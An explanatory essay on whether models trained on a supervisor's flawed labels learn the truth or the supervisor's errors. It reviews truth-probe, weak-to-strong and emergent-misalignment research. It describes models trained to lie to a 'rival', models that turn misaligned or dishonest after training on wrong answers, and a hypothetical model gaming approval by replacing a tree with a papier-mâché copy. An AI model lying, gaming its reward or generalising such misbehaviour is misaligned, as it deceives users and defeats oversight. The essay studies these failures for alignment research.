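The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an AI that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so a small change in what the AI stores can suddenly change the honest answer. The mushrooms raise a similar difficulty, since a death cap and a green look-alike may differ very little in appearance but require different answers.

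These counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work for every possible AI, but it could still work for the networks that developers train. For example, an AI could store everything as sentences, but that possibility is little evidence of how likely such an AI is.

### How few bits the truth needs

Gao reports that Collin Burns, who led the OpenAI experiment on weak supervisors, has argued that it takes surprisingly little information to specify the truth. The argument uses difficult questions that the AI can answer and people cannot, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which was an open problem when Gao wrote. "What is true" and "what people think is true" will give different answers to some of these questions. The correct answers exist even if nobody knows them, so a list of them also exists, and that list would pick out the truth.

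The list could be short. If the student has 1,024 candidate concepts and each question halves the remaining candidates, ten correct answers will leave only one.

This supports the assumption that the true concept takes few bits, which is one of the conditions for the window. It does not make the supervisor-error concept take more bits or provide the answers on the list. The amateur can't provide them either, having mislabelled every photograph that could separate the two concepts.

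Mixing a few correct labels in with the rest isn't enough either. If the developers correct one label out of 1,000, a student with the error concept can record the correction as a single exception, which takes about 10 bits. Assuming that the two concepts take about the same number of bits, the developers would have to correct roughly half of the 100 misleading labels before the true concept gave the shorter record. A few correct labels are far more useful if the developers keep them separate and reject any student that gets them wrong.

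Gao doubts that a short description would be enough for a neural network to learn the direct translator, which may be easy to describe but very hard to learn. For instance, "the prime factors of this number" is a short phrase, but finding the factors of a thousand-digit number may take more computation than any ordinary computer can do. Gao also notes that if no training case requires the translator, the network may never develop it, even if it understands what we are asking for.

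Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human answers, since a model that imitates people may copy their errors. Their method searches inside the model for something that behaves as truth should. For example, it should not classify both a statement and its negation as true.

Many other features also pass this test. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can be just as consistent. "This mushroom has a green cap" and its negation are never both true, and a sensible beginner would not accept both "this is a death cap" and "this is not a death cap". Consistency can therefore rule out some candidates, but it does not separate the truth from what a beginner believes.

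### Learning from consequences

A commenter on Gao's essay suggested that the problem may be specific to models that only predict text. A model that acts in the world and receives feedback has to connect human words to real things. If someone asks it to cut down a tree, it must find out which object to cut. Gao replied that the person giving the feedback can still make mistakes. The model could cut down the tree, put a papier-mâché copy in its place, and receive the same approval as if the tree were still standing.

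Each is right about a different kind of feedback. If the reward depends on what a person believes, acting in the world does not remove the person's errors. If it depends on something the person's beliefs can't change, the student may start to lose reward by repeating those errors. Suppose a student chooses mushrooms for dinner and the amateur rates the meal. Death cap poisoning usually causes no symptoms for at least six hours, so the student would be rewarded for a dish of white death caps if the reward came from a rating given at the table, but not if it came from a blood test of liver function three days later.

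With the blood tests, the error concept no longer predicts every reward, so the true concept becomes useful to the student. The student might still learn to predict the amateur's rating and the blood test separately, and the developers would have to make sure it acts on the right prediction. Like the laboratory test for amatoxins, the blood tests help only if they cover some white death caps.

Many tasks have no equivalent of the blood test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine the plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe. They argue that many tasks in this research have no clear standard of success and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. They expect the results to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

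## Experiments that set the truth against a supervisor's errors

To test availability, researchers take a model that gives wrong answers and check whether a probe can still read the right ones from its internal activity. They usually fit the probe with correct labels, so a good result shows that the model has the true concept, but not that bad labels would lead a student to use it. To test selection, they train a student on flawed labels and check its answers on the cases the labeller gets wrong. For the amateur's student, those cases are the white death caps and the green look-alikes.

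### Students that learn from wrong answers

Recent tests of whether models learn the truth despite a supervisor's errors have mostly had poor results. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) trained language models first on unreliable demonstrations and then on unreliable comparisons between pairs of answers. The models copied errors from the demonstrations and performed far worse than models trained on correct ones. Training on comparisons, a common final step in building a chatbot, failed when the comparisons were unreliable. Using the same human feedback to correct the demonstrations worked better, even when the errors were more like those that people make.

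Human labels can also limit a model's performance. In one task from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must pick the one the man wrote. Language models are much better at this than people, but they did not make full use of their ability when the prompt contained examples labelled by people. These labels were given in a prompt rather than used for training, but they came from people, whereas Burns and colleagues used small models as supervisors.

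Some theoretical work examines when a student can outperform a teacher that relies on a *spurious correlation*, a feature that usually accompanies the true concept without being part of it, as green caps accompany death caps. Cases where only one of the two is present form a minority group, which makes up 10% of the amateur's photographs. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proves that, with plentiful labels, the student improves on its teacher if this group makes up the same share of both their training data. If the shares differ, the student may not improve. In one example, the group is 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's. The penalty grows with the square of the difference, so this 30-point gap carries nine times the penalty of a 10-point gap.

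In this theory, the student also gains more when its representation of the inputs is less like its teacher's. Similarity between models gave some support to availability, but here it would count against selection. The amateur is a harder case than the teacher in the proof, which learned from correct labels and picked up the spurious feature only because of the mixture it saw.

A capable model may believe that some of the answers it is trained on are wrong. For *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained language models on answers ranging from subtly to grossly wrong. The more strongly a model believed that its training answers were wrong, the worse it behaved, even on unrelated questions. Models trained on mildly wrong mathematics gave misaligned (harmful or dishonest) answers 4% of the time, compared with over 60% for the most wrong dataset. Internal measures of overconfidence and dishonesty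 also rose.

This is an unusual test of selection, because the true concept fitted none of the labels and was never a good solution. The models' belief in the true answers also fell as the training answers got worse. They may have lost the true concept, or kept it and stopped using it, and it would take a probe to tell which. The result suggests that if the amateur's student knows white death caps are deadly but is rewarded for calling them harmless, it might learn something about telling falsehoods as well as about mushrooms.

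### Whether a truth probe carries over to new settings

If a model represents truth in one general way, a probe trained to separate true from false statements in one subject should also work in another. The results so far conflict, and all of them concern availability.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally failed on others. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The title overstates this a little. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles, so probes with a cosine near 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, still have a good deal in common. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a much better result for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions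 than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

Part of the disagreement may come from which layers of the network researchers probe. They often score a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on simple statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. But when the statements contained "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem. Perhaps the early layers represent something like whether two things go together, which matches truth in simple statements but is the opposite of truth in statements with "not".

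The choice of training data matters too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on one of five types of truth worked well on the others. Probes fitted on sycophancy did not carry over to those five types, and probes fitted on a form of lying with inverted expectations scored only about 0.28 on them. But probes fitted on all the datasets did well on every one. So the model had a general direction for truth, but data from a single setting was often not enough to find it.

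*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how narrow data can mislead. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and flip for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded a model for doing this until it lied to the rival every time, then fitted a probe only on conversations with the ally.

The true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same with the ally and always opposite with the rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with the ally could therefore be tracking either one, just as a student that has never seen a white death cap could have learned the species or the colour. In conversations with the rival, this probe scored 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the model should give. Anyone who took it for a truth probe would have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth. But when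 Jayabahu fitted a probe on conversations with both characters, using the true bit as the label, it scored 1.000.

So the true bit was available all along. The better probe also had about twice as many examples, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy. When models had to work out the bit themselves, none lied reliably.

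Probes fitted on the ally did not always follow the expected answer either. In two other models, which gave the rival the same reply whatever the bit was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. In another experiment, two probes both scored perfectly on new conversations with the ally, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival. A perfect score on cases where two concepts agree is therefore almost no evidence of which one a probe has found.

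### Looking for truth without labels

The best-known way to look for truth without labels is *contrast-consistent search*, the consistency method that Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in 2022. It presents each question to the model twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". A probe gives the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to make this sum as small as possible over all the questions:

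[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term discourages the probe from scoring both versions near 0.5. It is 0.25 when both scores are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

But a probe can make both terms zero without using any information about the answers, by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a green cap. It sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property is present, and does the reverse when it is absent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* uses this argument to prove its claim that arbitrary features are just as consistent as knowledge.

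In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods and methods that learn from correct labels on a much easier task. The tests examine which concept a method selects, though they involve no flawed labels. In one test, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the answer in one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of these features to the model.

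Naming the wanted concept in the prompt didn't solve the problem. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was left-wing, every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better for almost every method, except a group that combined many probes. The methods were also about as confident in their verdicts on political ideals, which have no objectively correct answer, as on mathematics.

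Without labels, a model may not find a concept that isn't prominent at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also describes a person who likes only poems that mention the sun. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and without labels it did no better than chance. Nobody could have guessed this preference, so even a very capable student can still need labels.

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in 2023. For *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance (50%), and several methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead. They then tried a more realistic distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice on each review, and the methods learned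 to predict her opinion. The methods failed to select whether the review itself was positive, even though the model still represented this less prominently.

In a further experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still learned her opinion on the topic those views affected. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points.

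### Large students of small supervisors

The experiment by Burns and colleagues remains the standard test of whether flawed labels can pick out the true concept. They trained a student model on a supervisor's labels and measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 70% with the supervisor's labels but would reach 80% with correct ones, the student has recovered half of the gap.

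| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some closely matched pairs |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The weakest result is on human preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

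The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, including when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised typical recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or made results worse, when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor.

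The trend with size would be encouraging if it held for human supervisors, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than these students imitated small models. A smaller experiment in their appendix tests an extreme case. They included the supervisor's answer with each question, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", so that a student could match the labels by repeating it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%.

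They also varied the mistakes while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. Students quickly began to reproduce wrong labels that followed a simple rule, such as falling on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random. In a simpler setting, where each student could compute its supervisor's labels exactly, students did little better than their supervisors. These results support the distinction between systematic errors and random slips, and come close to a direct test of selection.

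When Burns and colleagues trained a large model on flawed labels, the training made the truth easier to read inside the model, even where its own answers were wrong. A probe fitted with correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original model, and a new probe fitted the same way after the training was right 78% of the time, not far below the 82% of a model trained fully on correct labels. *Knowingly Wrong* suggests the opposite effect when all the labels are wrong, so the share of correct labels probably matters a great deal.

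An experiment with photographs supports the result with less reliance on human text. DINO, a model that had learned from images without labels, was then trained on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The larger DINO model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Its earlier training included no human opinions about the classes, but it also included nothing likely to teach it which errors AlexNet makes.

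Later researchers have tried to separate good labels from bad ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak supervisors still perform worse than students trained on correct labels, and proposes judging each weak label by the student's internal activity. If the student represents the white mushroom as a death cap, the developers could discard the label "harmless". This would use the concept's availability in the student to repair its selection. But the function that judges the labels must learn what trustworthy labels have in common, and if it learns this from ordinary cases, it is subject to the same ambiguity as Jayabahu's probe.

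### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In another experiment, the researchers knew exactly which mistakes a model had learned. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and trained eight language models on each, for a total of 96 trained models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a systematically wrong answer when "Bob" appeared. For example, in the addition task Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

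Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They noticed that such a probe could have learned either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to say. In the middle layers the probes had mostly learned the correct answer, but in later layers the results became less predictable. Jayabahu's probes similarly read the true bit perfectly in earlier layers and reversed it only in later ones.

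The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's and Alice's contexts. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% on the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everyone's questions mixed together. Without training on any examples of Bob, the researchers could also detect his contexts from unusual internal activity, with an AUROC of 0.95.

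These results are good evidence that the true concept is available in the model, but little evidence that bad labels can select it, because the researchers trained the probes on labels they trusted. Training also rewarded each model for keeping the true concept, since it still had to answer correctly for Alice. The amateur's student learns only from labels like Bob's, and once colour predicts all of them, nothing in those labels would reward it for keeping track of the species.

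### Why a student may learn the broader lesson

A language model trained to give bad answers in one field often starts to misbehave in others. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It bears on selection because at least two lessons fit the training examples. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, could learn to give bad medical advice or to behave badly in general.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared these lessons in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. To teach only the narrow lesson, they had to penalise any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the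 penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to the general lesson.

The general lesson fitted the training examples better, required a smaller change to the model, and was less sensitive to random disturbances. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later tried several learning schedules on one narrow task. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the examples as well but behaved better elsewhere.

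Surprisingly, a general rule fits the medical examples better than a medical one. One suggestion in the discussion of the post was that the narrow rule needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that this check sometimes fails. Confident mistakes produce a very large training loss. For example, if the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 80%, its loss is 0.32 bits per example. Suppose the narrow model gives it 95% in nineteen cases out of twenty, but only 0.1% in the twentieth, when the check fails. Its average probability is higher, at about 90%, but so is its average loss, at 0.57 bits. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis.

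Readers of the post offered other explanations. One suggested that a generally bad character may be easier to represent, because human writing contains many characters who are bad in every respect and few who are bad only about medicine. Another pointed out that a language model wrote the training examples from a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and that this instruction may be easier to learn than a conditional rule.

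Emergent misalignment spreads less generally than its name suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a trained model misbehaves most on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and bad behaviour was −0.73. Changing the format of the same content, such as from advice to computer code, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in answer length. Which lesson a student model learns can evidently depend on features that have nothing to do with right and wrong.

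A preference for the broader lesson might favour the truth if the supervisor applies the true concept with an exception, like the mycologist who overlooks death caps under pines. The rule without the exception is broader, and the student can apply it without checking for pines. But both lessons fitted the training examples in the medical experiment, whereas the mycologist's labels contradict the broader rule at every death cap under a pine. A student that confidently ignores the exception incurs a large training loss each time, so the preference could help while such cases are rare and help less as they accumulate.

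Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. Misalignment still spread when a sixth of the examples were bad. But with one part bad advice to twelve parts good, the model gave bad advice on fewer than 5% of medical questions, although every medical example in the mix was bad. The model mostly did not learn a systematic error on a recognisable type of case. It already gave good advice before this training, which favoured the true concept, and more examples or longer training might have changed the outcome.

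This preference helps the amateur's student less, since "has a green cap" needs no exceptions. A preference for broad lessons also makes a student apply more widely whatever character its labels suggest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites a finding that training on a set of facts can make a model more truthful about unrelated facts, perhaps because it takes on a truthful character. By the same reasoning, training on a beginner's mistakes could lead a model to take on a beginner's character.

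### How to test selection directly

A direct test would train many copies of one student while jointly varying how systematic the errors are, how well the student models the supervisor, and how many labels it gets. In their appendix experiments, Burns and colleagues varied the type of error and the ease of imitation separately. They did not test a supervisor whose habits the student had already learned in pretraining, which is the situation they warn about.

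Researchers could invent an amateur who judges mushrooms by cap colour and write forum posts in that person's voice. Before training on the amateur's labels, some students would read none of these posts, some a thousand and some a hundred thousand. Students who read fewer of them would read expert posts to make up the difference, so that all the students read the same amount about mushrooms. The amateur would mislabel 10% of the photographs in every version of the experiment, but the errors would follow cap colour in some versions, be random in others, and be an even mix of the two in the rest.

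The description-length calculation gives predictions for such a test. As before, suppose that the true concept takes 50 bits, and that the supervisor-error concept takes 250 bits for a student that hardly knows the amateur and 70 for one that knows the amateur well. If half of the errors are random, the error concept saves 0.183 bits per label instead of 0.469. The table shows the numbers of labels at which the true concept would give the shortest record.

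| Errors that follow the amateur's rule | Student hardly knows the amateur | Student knows the amateur well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 or more | 95 or more |
| Half | 95 to about 1,100 | 95 to about 110 |
| All | 95 to 426 | Never |

The exact numbers depend on invented description lengths, so the pattern matters more. Students should improve at first and then get worse as they receive more labels, and the decline should start earlier for students that model the amateur better.

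The score should come only from white death caps and green look-alikes, because a student that copies every mistake still gets 90% of the whole collection right. To separate selection from availability, researchers would fit a probe with correct labels that include these cases, as Jayabahu's results suggest they should. They would apply that probe before and after the student's training and also fit a new one afterwards, since either probe alone could mislead. They would keep the length and format of the answers constant, and ask unrelated questions to see whether the student had learned to be careless or dishonest in general.

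A further version could add a few correct labels. Li and Cai prove that, for students that learn linearly, the number of correct labels needed depends on the questions the flawed labels leave open, not on the size of the student's representation. If this holds for larger networks, a few well-chosen white death caps could be enough to show which concept a student has learned, and perhaps to change it.

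The most informative test would use students that know the amateur well and train on thousands of labels whose errors all follow the rule. If these students still recognised white death caps, even after more training and without correct labels to learn this from, neither fit to the labels nor a shorter description could explain their answers. Something else in their inductive bias would have to favour the species.
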